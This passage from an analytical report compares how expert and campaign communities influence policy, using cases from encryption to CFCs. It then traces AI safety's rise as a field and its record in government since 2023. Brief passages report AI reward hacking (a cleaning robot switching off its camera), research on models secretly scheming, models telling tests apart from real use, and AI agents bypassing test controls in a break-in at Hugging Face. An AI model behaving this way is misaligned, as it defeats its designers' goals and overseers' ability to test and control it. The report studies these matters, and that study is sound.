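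An economic ally is a powerful company or industry that wanted the same result, such as DuPont on CFCs or software firms on encryption. In the patent fight, small firms and Red Hat helped the campaigners, while Microsoft and Nokia opposed them. The NSA and the FBI opposed the outsiders in all three encryption cases. McNamara came to accept the arms controllers' theory, but missile defence was the military's own programme.

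A venue had to answer if it was required to give the community a formal yes or no, as a court is once it hears a lawsuit. CALEA could not become law without Congress. The lawsuit over CFCs put pressure only on the American regulator, and other governments were not obliged to sign a treaty.

Some of the levels are also debatable. American officials dropped Clipper but later asked for other ways to read encrypted messages, and the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years before President Bush ended it. In the DeCSS case, an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld the ban. Drexler did not get the study he wanted, though Congress still asked for advice on the safety of self-replicating machines.

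Eight of the eleven communities got most of what they asked for. The exceptions were Drexler and the opponents of CALEA and the copyright act.

### Comparing cases in pairs

The US government pursued Clipper and CALEA in the same years, with many of the same officials and opponents. Clipper threatened companies' sales, whereas CALEA came with money to help cover carriers' costs. This suggests that the cost to industry decided both results. But the cases also differ in cohesion, in whether anyone had a device to test, and in whether the scheme was compulsory, so comparing them cannot show which of these four differences mattered. Clipper telephones sold poorly for reasons other than Blaze's paper, which supports the cost explanation.

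The campaigns over encryption exports and the copyright act are a better match. Both tried to undo an existing American restriction on software, the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed lawsuits in both, and appeals judges in both accepted that code can be speech. The export campaign won despite opposition from the NSA, and it had the software industry behind it. The copyright campaign faced film studios and had no large industry on its side. Industry's position therefore seems to matter more than opposition from security agencies. One weakness in this comparison is that the administration could relax export rules by itself, but only Congress or the courts could undo the copyright act.

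Agreement within a profession seems to affect who writes its rules. The biologists who agreed at Asilomar largely shaped the rules that NIH adopted, while those who split over gain-of-function research got a ban that neither side had drafted. However, nobody fell ill from recombinant DNA, whereas the pandemic made virology a partisan subject, so virologists might have lost control of the rules even if they had agreed.

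The treaties on missile defence and CFCs suggest that an industry can help a rule last. Once DuPont could sell substitutes, it had a commercial reason to want CFCs gone everywhere. Few American companies had a comparable reason to want missile interceptors banned.

### Which factors recur

No factor in the table is present in all eight successes. Cohesion comes closest, appearing in seven if "partly" counts as present. The exception is gain-of-function research, where cohesion is missing only because the table treats two rival camps as one community. If each camp were counted separately, cohesion would look necessary. It is not enough, since the programmers who defended DeCSS were united and lost.

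All six communities with at least a partial demonstration won, and so did two without one. All four with an economic ally won, and so did four without one. Demonstrations and economic allies therefore look helpful but not necessary. A venue that has to answer seems to help less, because three of the five communities that had one won, compared with five of the six that did not. Such a venue ensures that outsiders get a decision, but it may go against them, as it did for the magazine that published DeCSS.

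Separating commercial products from activities that governments run or pay for shows a clearer pattern. The cases on CFCs, Clipper, encryption exports, CALEA, software patents and the copyright act concerned things that companies sell. The four communities with at least some powerful companies on their side won, and the two without lost. In the other five cases, governments paid for the clinical trials, nanotechnology, missiles and biology. None of these five communities had a powerful industry behind it, but four won.

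Three of the four had something else that officials needed. AIDS researchers needed patients to follow the rules of their trials, American leaders needed a theory of a kind of war that nobody had fought, and NIH needed safety rules it did not know how to write. The critics of gain-of-function research had less to offer until the pandemic made officials want an independent board. Drexler had nothing the government needed, and a trade group lobbied against him.

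### Evidence from 98 random issues

Eleven well-known cases cannot show how often outsiders win in general. To avoid that problem, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) chose issues at random for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled from the reports that organisations must file when they lobby the US government, so the most active organisations were the most likely to appear, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to the fees clinical social workers could claim in nursing homes. The team collected 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for about four years.

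Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after the first two-year Congress, and on 58 after the second. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, with 27 significant changes and 13 modest ones after four years. Lobbying on 62 of the issues began before the study's first two years and continued after them. A more hopeful commentary from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that the success rate might have passed 50 per cent if the study had run longer.

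Money and other resources predicted the results poorly. The researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and compared the sides' lobbying budgets, campaign contributions, members and staff. The side with more of a given resource won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. According to the book's synopsis, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

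Money may still matter. Most sides included both rich and poor groups, and a rich side usually attracted rich opponents. Existing policy also reflects earlier victories by the wealthy. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner told Pacific Standard for *K Street and the Status Quo*. Large imbalances in resources were rare. Sides that wanted change had a large resource advantage on only 12 issues and got change on five of them, about the same rate as in the whole sample. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage on seven issues and lost only one.

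This is compatible with the importance of economic allies in the eleven cases, because DuPont and the telephone makers affected policy through business decisions as well as lobbying. DuPont could make substitutes for CFCs, and other manufacturers could decline to build Clipper into their telephones. A comparison of lobbying budgets would not capture either decision. One issue in the random sample also resembles the CFC case. A report found that cutting the sulphur in petrol would reduce harmful emissions far more than other changes, such as redesigning engines. Carmakers and environmentalists supported the cut, oil refiners struggled to argue against the science, and the rule survived a change of president.

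### The missing column

Baumgartner and colleagues found that the position of the president's administration mattered more than any resource. When the administration stayed out or defended existing policy, the policy had an 88 per cent chance of surviving the first two years, holding other factors constant. When the administration pushed for change, that chance fell to 29 per cent. Sides that wanted change had a 24 per cent chance of getting at least some of it, but only 6 per cent if the administration opposed them.

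In the late 1990s, the AIDS protest group ACT UP joined other citizen groups in asking for a rule that would let manufacturers make cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa. Their main opponent was the trade association of the American drug companies, one of the best-funded lobbies in Washington. ACT UP had no lobbyists and, according to its website, no paid staff. Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill, but President Clinton, who supported the citizen groups, then put it into effect by executive order.

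The table of eleven outcomes should probably also have a column for allies in government. The arms controllers had McNamara, the atmospheric scientists had Benedick, and AIDS activists had at least a willing listener in Fauci. Such support might explain some results that the table credits to other factors. But filling in the column would require judging whether each official already supported the community or was persuaded by it, and only the second would be evidence of influence.

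One experiment suggests that information influences legislators more when it comes from an insider, which matters to outsiders whose main asset is knowledge. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) arranged for legislators in a southern state to receive briefings on 16 bills about veterans. Some heard from a disabled veteran who campaigned on the subject, and others heard the same information from a legislative staffer. Legislators publicly backed 16.3 per cent of the bills on which they had no briefing, 13.5 per cent after the campaigner's briefings and 26.7 per cent after the staffer's. Part of the increase after the staffer's briefings was due to chance in which bills the staffer covered, and the adjusted effect was about 4 percentage points.

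Three further experiments with professional lobbyists in a northern state also found no effect. They are weaker tests because they counted legislators' tweets, and hardly any legislators tweeted. The first one is still relevant to outsiders because the same facts had more effect when someone inside the institution presented them.

### Is blocking easier than building?

Three of the five blocking campaigns won, compared with five of the six building campaigns, so these eleven cases do not show that blocking is easier. The random sample suggests that it is, since existing policy survived on most issues. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because some blocking campaigns opposed new proposals while others opposed existing rules. Opponents of Clipper, CALEA and the software patent directive were resisting new proposals. Opponents of export controls and the copyright act wanted to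 remove existing rules, so the advantage of the status quo worked against them, as it does against building campaigns.

Several later studies suggest that resisting a proposal is easier than promoting one. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organisations' positions on each bill are public. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when it was against them. It did not seem to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that, on a large American climate bill, companies that expected to lose money lobbied more effectively than companies that expected to gain. The evidence is not overwhelming, and a literature review, *informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*,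 gives only 70 per cent confidence that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it.

*Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used AI to estimate the positions of about 12,000 organisations on 42,000 bills in Congress between 2009 and 2022. Support rose as successful bills neared enactment, while opposition rose sharply late in the life of vetoed bills. This is only a correlation, and organisations may take a position because they can foresee the outcome. The method was also least accurate at recognising opposition. A language model extracted positions from lobbying reports, but a second model inferred about 70 per cent of all the positions from networks of lobbyists and legislators.

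In the European Union, resisting a proposal looks much harder. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, examined 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 and the positions 1,043 organisations took on them. Businesses mostly defended the existing rules and mostly lost ground, while citizen groups gained. The Commission tends to propose only laws with enough support to pass. Businesses did better when an issue caused little conflict or the European Parliament had less power. Similarly, Gross, in *Keeping the status quo*, attributes businesses' success in defeating an EU plan for collective lawsuits partly to the lack of media attention.

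The European and American findings are consistent if the status quo's advantage is greatest before a proposal reaches the decision agenda. The random American sample included issues that never got that far, while the European study began once the Commission had made a formal proposal. On this reading, blocking a measure is easiest before anyone is committed to it. The campaigners against software patents won after the Commission had proposed its directive, which makes their victory more impressive. They had two of the conditions that help citizen groups in the European study, a Parliament with a real vote and a loud public dispute.

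Groups that want new rules can fail even when nobody opposes them. According to the political science site Good Authority, some American citizen groups wanted changes to criminal justice that no organised group resisted, but they lacked the momentum to achieve them. Advocates of change also formed rival sides promoting different changes on 22 of the 98 issues, whereas defenders of existing policy nearly always formed a single side. Cohesion may therefore matter more for groups seeking new rules, because they have to agree on one of many possible changes.

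### How far to trust the comparison

The eleven cases are famous, and ignored communities rarely become famous. In eight of the cases, the community wanted to change existing policy, and six of those eight succeeded (75 per cent), compared with 41 per cent of issues in the random sample. A list that included forgotten campaigns would probably contain some that failed despite a good demonstration and a united community.

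The eleven cases are also not independent, so they provide less information than eleven separate experiments would. The Electronic Frontier Foundation took part in four of them, and its losses over CALEA pushed it towards the lawsuits that later helped free source code from export controls. Gain-of-function policy grew out of a system of NIH rules that began with Asilomar.

With so few cases, a factor can match the results by chance. Suppose that a factor has no influence but happens to be present in three of the five blocking campaigns. There are ten ways to choose three campaigns out of five, so it has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the three winners exactly. The chance that at least one of five such factors does so is

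1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or about 41 per cent. In the table, two factors match exactly: a checkable demonstration and an economic ally. Two or more matches would occur by chance only about 8 per cent of the time, but that assumes that whoever filled in the table did not know who had won.

The doubtful "no" for demonstration in the DeCSS case affects which factors appear to have decided the blocking campaigns. As the table stands, a demonstration and an economic ally explain the results equally well. But DeCSS was a working program that anyone could run, and its spread showed that the ban would not keep films locked, which does bear on the policy. Changing the "no" to "yes" would give the losing side a demonstration and leave an economic ally as the only factor that separates winners from losers. Anyone who knows that the programmers lost will be tempted to judge their demonstration irrelevant to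 the policy.

Larger samples are also sensitive to such choices. The July 2008 manuscript of Baumgartner and colleagues reports that the side with more high-level allies in government won on 45 per cent of 31 issues. In the November lecture *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, Baumgartner (2008) put the figure at 78 per cent of 23 issues. The later count excluded ties, but this does not fully explain the difference, because the number of wins also rose from 14 to 18. Both versions find that existing policy usually survives, so that finding is more secure. However, the sample had weak coverage of issues that only courts or agencies handled, and several of the eleven cases were handled that way. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the 98 issues to ask whether the winners are still winning.

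A fairer test would be to record the codes before the result is known. Apple's challenge to the British order on encrypted backups would suit this, because the tribunal will not hear it until 2027. The challenge seeks to block a measure, Apple is a very powerful economic ally, security agencies are on the other side, and the tribunal has to answer. Cryptographers are largely united but have no checkable demonstration, since the order is secret. All four communities with an economic ally won in the past, so the table predicts that Apple will win. A loss would be evidence against the apparent power of an industry ally, from the first case chosen without hindsight.

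## How AI safety became a recognised field of expertise

In the early 2000s, people who worried that intelligent machines might escape human control were in much the same position as Drexler's followers in nanotechnology. Both groups were warning about a machine that nobody had built, and few university scientists took them seriously. Drexler ended up outside the field he had made famous, but the AI safety community (the researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI) now has members in leading companies, universities and governments.

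### From a forum to a government institute

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces concern about AI safety to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more efficient. Organised work began around 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also started LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking, which *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes as a main centre of discussion about AI risk for over a decade. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the danger, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach into them. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, later brought the field recruits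 and donations.

Established computer scientists joined the field in the mid-2010s. Belfield calls a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico a landmark. It led to an open letter for safe and beneficial AI that more than 8,000 people signed. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety centre at Berkeley, and Dario Amodei and colleagues published a list of five problems that programmers could study on ordinary systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt might switch off its camera. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit this list with turning philosophical concerns into a technical research programme.

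In 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* called AI safety a "nascent" field and noted that it had no conference of its own. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to about 1,290 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

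Governments then began to employ the field's researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the country's science and technology ministry, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

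AI safety probably succeeded where Drexler failed because the technology it dealt with was built. Smalley could tell people that no molecular assembler existed, but by 2023 anyone could talk to a capable AI system. AI companies also had a use for researchers who could make models do what people asked, whereas chemists had no use for Drexler's work.

### A culture with its own institutions

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published a study of how the AI safety community produces knowledge and passes it on. They described what people did in four areas, without surveying or counting members. Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked on the project, lists these areas as online community-building, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

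Forums and career advice bring people into the field. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, debates the future of AI online and takes a job building language models because the group has persuaded her that this is how to reduce the danger. Forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities influence what members consider urgent. Research papers turn concerns about AI into technical problems, and prizes pay newcomers to work on questions that the community has chosen.

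Each practice reinforces the others, so members may seldom meet anyone who doubts the community's starting assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues worried that the community mixes moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that its members carry this mixture into companies, universities and policy organisations. Navaie (2026) discusses their study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* in relation to the risk of a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same mistake because they learned from the same sources.

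There is good evidence that the community is close-knit. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is also one of the field's largest funders, describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and go out with one another. Someone hiring for a new team can message a friend instead of checking a stranger's record, which saves time but favours people who already belong. Members still disagree in public. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out step by step what happens inside a model, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for it "misguided".

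Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, describes a much more varied group, with members from many countries and professions, including AI developers who would lose money if governments regulated them. He finds this variety partly because he counts people who had raised similar doubts without calling themselves members, so the inner circle that Ahmed and colleagues described could still be uniform.

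### Haas's four criteria

Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an epistemic community, but they use the term for any community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas's definition is stricter, and AI safety meets some of its four criteria better than others.

The AI safety community comes closest on values. Its members want to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe, and Frazier thinks that shared concern is all that membership requires. But some members build the most powerful models because they believe careful people should do it, while members of the campaign group PauseAI protest against building them at all.

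Members also broadly share causal beliefs. In 2020 Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, set out the central one, that people might build agents much more intelligent than themselves whose goals conflict with theirs, and then lose control of them. Members disagree about how likely this is. Roytburg and Miller contrast Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, with Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction. Bostrom's view supports preparing carefully for superintelligence, while Yudkowsky's supports stopping its development.

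The field is weakest on shared tests of whether its findings are valid. Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, for five good practices. None cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Navaie did all the coding, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for a field whose researchers want governments to act on their findings.

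Many researchers also publish on preprint servers or LessWrong because peer review takes months. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from about 50 years ago of whether apes could learn language. The ape researchers often saw what they hoped to see, and the paper warns that safety researchers who expect rogue AI may do the same. It treats the danger as serious and calls for better evidence of it.

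AI safety also has a policy enterprise as Haas loosely defines the term. It would not meet a stricter definition that required members to agree on a remedy, because their proposals range from testing models to halting their development. A community can have influence despite such disagreement, as the arms controllers Adler studied did.

### What counts as safety

Many researchers would say AI safety means preventing harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, call this the Safety Conception. They argue that the field often works with a narrower Catastrophic Conception, which covers only or mainly catastrophic risks from future systems. They cite an influential paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI whose definition of the subject emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks", meaning distant risks and rare but extreme ones.

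A researcher who shows that a hiring program rejects qualified women is preventing harm from AI. Under a narrow definition of AI safety, her work falls outside the field, so an official who wants advice from safety experts may never call her. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for a broad definition that includes all work to prevent harm from AI. They argue that it explains what existing safety research has in common, and that it would probably reduce more harm because funders and officials would judge each project on its merits. One objection is that a field covering every harm might neglect the rare, extreme ones that nobody else studies. Another is that specialists need common methods, and auditing a hiring program has little in common with testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

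Official documents have moved towards the narrow definition. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research for governments, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped all four from the second edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, explaining that other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel, would cover the broader concerns. Silva finds a similar boundary in most of the plans that AI companies publish for managing severe risks. These plans cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's plans address it.

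### The dispute with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can challenge. Many of them argue that worrying about speculative disasters takes money and attention from people AI is already harming, a view Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. As an example of existing harm, Silva cites a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Wang recalls that at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether a deepfake made by an abusive partner was not "existential" for the woman in it.

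Some safety researchers argue that extinction would be worse than any other harm. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Others say that ethics researchers recommend things like "justice", which an engineer cannot easily build into a model.

Tegmark's argument depends on how likely extinction is and whether anyone can do much about it now. A one-in-ten chance this century would justify a great deal of attention even if other problems got less, but the ethics side would be right if the chance were one in a billion. The distraction argument also assumes that the two fields compete for the same resources. Silva found that safety overtook ethics as a share of papers, but that could happen without ethics losing any money or researchers.

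Silva found that only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. These results may partly reflect how the study sorted the papers. A language model had to put each paper in a single category, and its instructions defined safety by risks such as misuse and loss of control, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics. Silva calls these definitions the study's main design decision. Researchers' own choice of words is better evidence, and only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms.

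AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other, while 5 per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of the links between them. But the study sorted papers by keyword, and co-authors share their paper's keywords, which makes the groups look more separate. By the same method, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields. The division may be sharper between research teams, and between public figures, than within individual researchers' work.

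Some critics in AI ethics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace the safety movement's ideas to eugenics, and Silva builds on their argument. That history may help explain which harms the field overlooks, but it cannot show whether an advanced AI system would escape control.

### Boundary work in both directions

Until recently, most academics considered people who worried about AI and extinction "very fringe", David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion to the feeling that someone is trying to recruit you to a religion. Opponents also use the word "doomer", which describes a person's temperament rather than their argument, so researchers cannot refute it with an experiment.

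The charge that the field is speculative has more substance, because nobody has observed a superintelligent machine. It was strongest when the field had only thought experiments. In September 2026 a UN-backed scientific panel warned about safeguards and loss of control, citing the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (IBTimes UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*, 2026). The break-in does not prove that a more capable system would threaten humanity, but critics can no longer say that loss of control is purely hypothetical.

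The safety community also draws boundaries between insiders and outsiders. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective version of LessWrong, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, and doing alignment research for a living is not enough. In 2023, Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for avoiding mainstream conferences, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

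Gieryn would expect people in AI safety to describe their field differently to different audiences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found it described both as a mission to prevent catastrophe and as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that makes engineered systems less dangerous. The first description appeals to donors who want to save the world, and the second sounds reassuring to a university department or a regulator. Both can be sincere, as Tyndall's descriptions of science were. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not show that the same people switch between them.

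### Fellowships, tests and a consensus report

Policy fellowships place people with technical knowledge inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has received money from donors linked to effective altruism, places fellows who specialise in AI and other emerging technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in a senator's office can suggest questions for a hearing or comment on a draft bill. In the experiment on veterans' bills, legislators responded somewhat more to a staffer than to a campaigner, which suggests why fellowships may work.

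Other researchers gained standing by testing models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, all run such tests. Officials can use the results without accepting any theory about superintelligence. For example, the institute estimates how many months leading open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills, and that estimate shrank between 2025 and 2026.

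These tests are the field's nearest equivalent to Blaze's attack on Clipper, but outsiders can freely repeat them only on open-weight models. For closed models they need the company's permission. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to examine models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Bengio and colleagues reported that testing has also become less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

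The *International AI Safety Report* is the field's closest equivalent to the scientific assessments that support the Montreal Protocol. Governments asked for it at the 2023 summit, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that year, including the *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards. The second and latest full edition came out in February 2026.

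More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, while the writers decided the content and made no policy recommendations. The writers included staff of Apollo Research and other safety organisations, as well as Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a prominent critic of claims that superintelligence is imminent. His colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser.

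The report is only partly a consensus, since according to its disclaimer it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. Its authors could therefore work quickly and avoid diplomatic bargaining over the text, but no government committed to the findings. The report's main contribution to framing the debate is the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. This puts some of the burden of proof on those who want to wait, whereas NTIA's test of marginal risk put it on those who wanted restrictions.

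The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI provides a second assessment with a wider scope. Its *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, covers seven areas, including jobs, human rights and children's safety, and warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's abilities. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Having the same person lead both assessments makes contradictions less likely, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between separately led bodies.

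### Belfield's forecast, six years later

In 2020 Belfield applied five of Cross's conditions for expert influence to AI researchers and forecast how each would change. Belfield expected the researchers' window of influence to narrow but not close.

| Condition | Forecast in 2020 | Late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Still uncertain, but the sense of crisis may fade | Still uncertain, with a stronger sense of crisis | Half right |
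| Experts have access to decision-makers | Access will continue | Some now work in government | Right |
| There is good data, and the aim fits existing norms | Data will improve | Many more tests, but models can recognise some of them | Half right |
| Experts act early, on technical questions | Terms of debate will become fixed, though new abilities will raise new problems | Basic terms remain open | Half right |
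| Experts are credible and united | Credibility will hold; unity is uncertain | Credibility has grown; safety and ethics are divided | Half right |

Belfield was most wrong about novelty. In November 2026, the first gap the Commons committee listed was that Britain had not defined the harms and acceptable risks, which it would have done years earlier if the debate had settled. However, Belfield did foresee the reason, naming language models as a kind of breakthrough that could keep raising new policy problems. The window has probably widened since 2020.

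The score for unity depends on who counts as part of the community. Belfield's "AI community" included ethics researchers, campaigners against autonomous weapons and protesting employees, and it now looks divided. The safety community alone is more united, especially in its view of the problem, but it represents fewer people.

Belfield also thought that AI researchers drew power from being scarce and expensive to replace. In June 2018, two months after the letter from 3,000 employees, Google announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract. But researchers' power depends on their employers and can weaken. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their researchers could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Employees with the best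 access to the most advanced systems may therefore be the least free to tell legislators what they have found.

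## From attention to binding rules: AI safety in government since 2023

At the start of 2023 the AI safety community had researchers, funders and a few well-placed allies, but hardly any laws existed that it had asked for. Since then governments have adopted much of its vocabulary, hired some of its members and enacted weakened versions of a few of its proposals. The five levels of influence (attention, framing, formal decision, implementation and durability) help show where its other proposals stalled.

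### Letters, summits and institutes

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

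The first letter failed by its own standard and the statement made no specific demand, but both affected attention and framing. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the three company heads a few days before the statement, and in June he announced an international summit. He also wanted Britain to lead in a new industry, and ChatGPT alone would have put AI on his agenda. But without that framing, a government might have called a meeting about jobs, copyright or discrimination. The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 focused on the most advanced models, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause catastrophic harm.

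Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at about the same time. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) reports that governments then agreed to link their institutes in a network, and that Bengio's team presented an interim scientific report at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. China took part in both summits, and Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing to discuss "red lines" for AI. Chatham House thought that scientists could keep talking when governments could not, but it warned that politicians can co-opt, reframe or blame independent expertise. By August 2024 the American institute had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This counts as implementation because officials were now doing tests that nobody in government had done before, though only with the companies' consent.

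In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also promised the White House that they would have their models tested internally and externally before release. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Safety groups had wanted both such plans and someone to enforce them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and no authority could penalise the delay.

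In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. This was less than the licensing some campaigners had asked for. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and needed no vote in Congress, so a president could issue or cancel it quickly.

Only the European Union wrote the new framing into binding law. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt mainly with particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Future of Life Institute and others asked legislators to cover general-purpose models as well. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving those models to codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. The final text of 2024 requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents.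 Some campaigners had also wanted developers to need a regulator's approval before release, but the Act does not require this.

### A veto, a revoked order and a new name

California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious American attempt to turn the community's ideas into law. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

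OpenAI, Google, Meta and large venture capital firms opposed SB 1047, as did several Democratic members of Congress. After Anthropic asked for changes, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it regulated models by size and cost, even when their use was harmless, and might miss small but dangerous ones. He was open to other AI regulation and signed more than a dozen other AI bills that season, on subjects such as deepfakes.

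President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, as his party's platform had promised. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to carry out the reporting requirement, the order's best-known provision, but never finished it, so the requirement had almost no lasting effect.

The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, considers the new name the best illustration of how quickly official interest had faded, and quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance: "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

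The new names show that the word "safety" had become a liability, but the community kept much of its work. Both institutions continued to test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, which a minister can describe as national security.

### What the states kept

In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Safety groups had campaigned against it, but so had 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-protection groups and musicians who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices. The opposition succeeded because it united groups that agreed on little else about AI, and safety groups were a small part of it.

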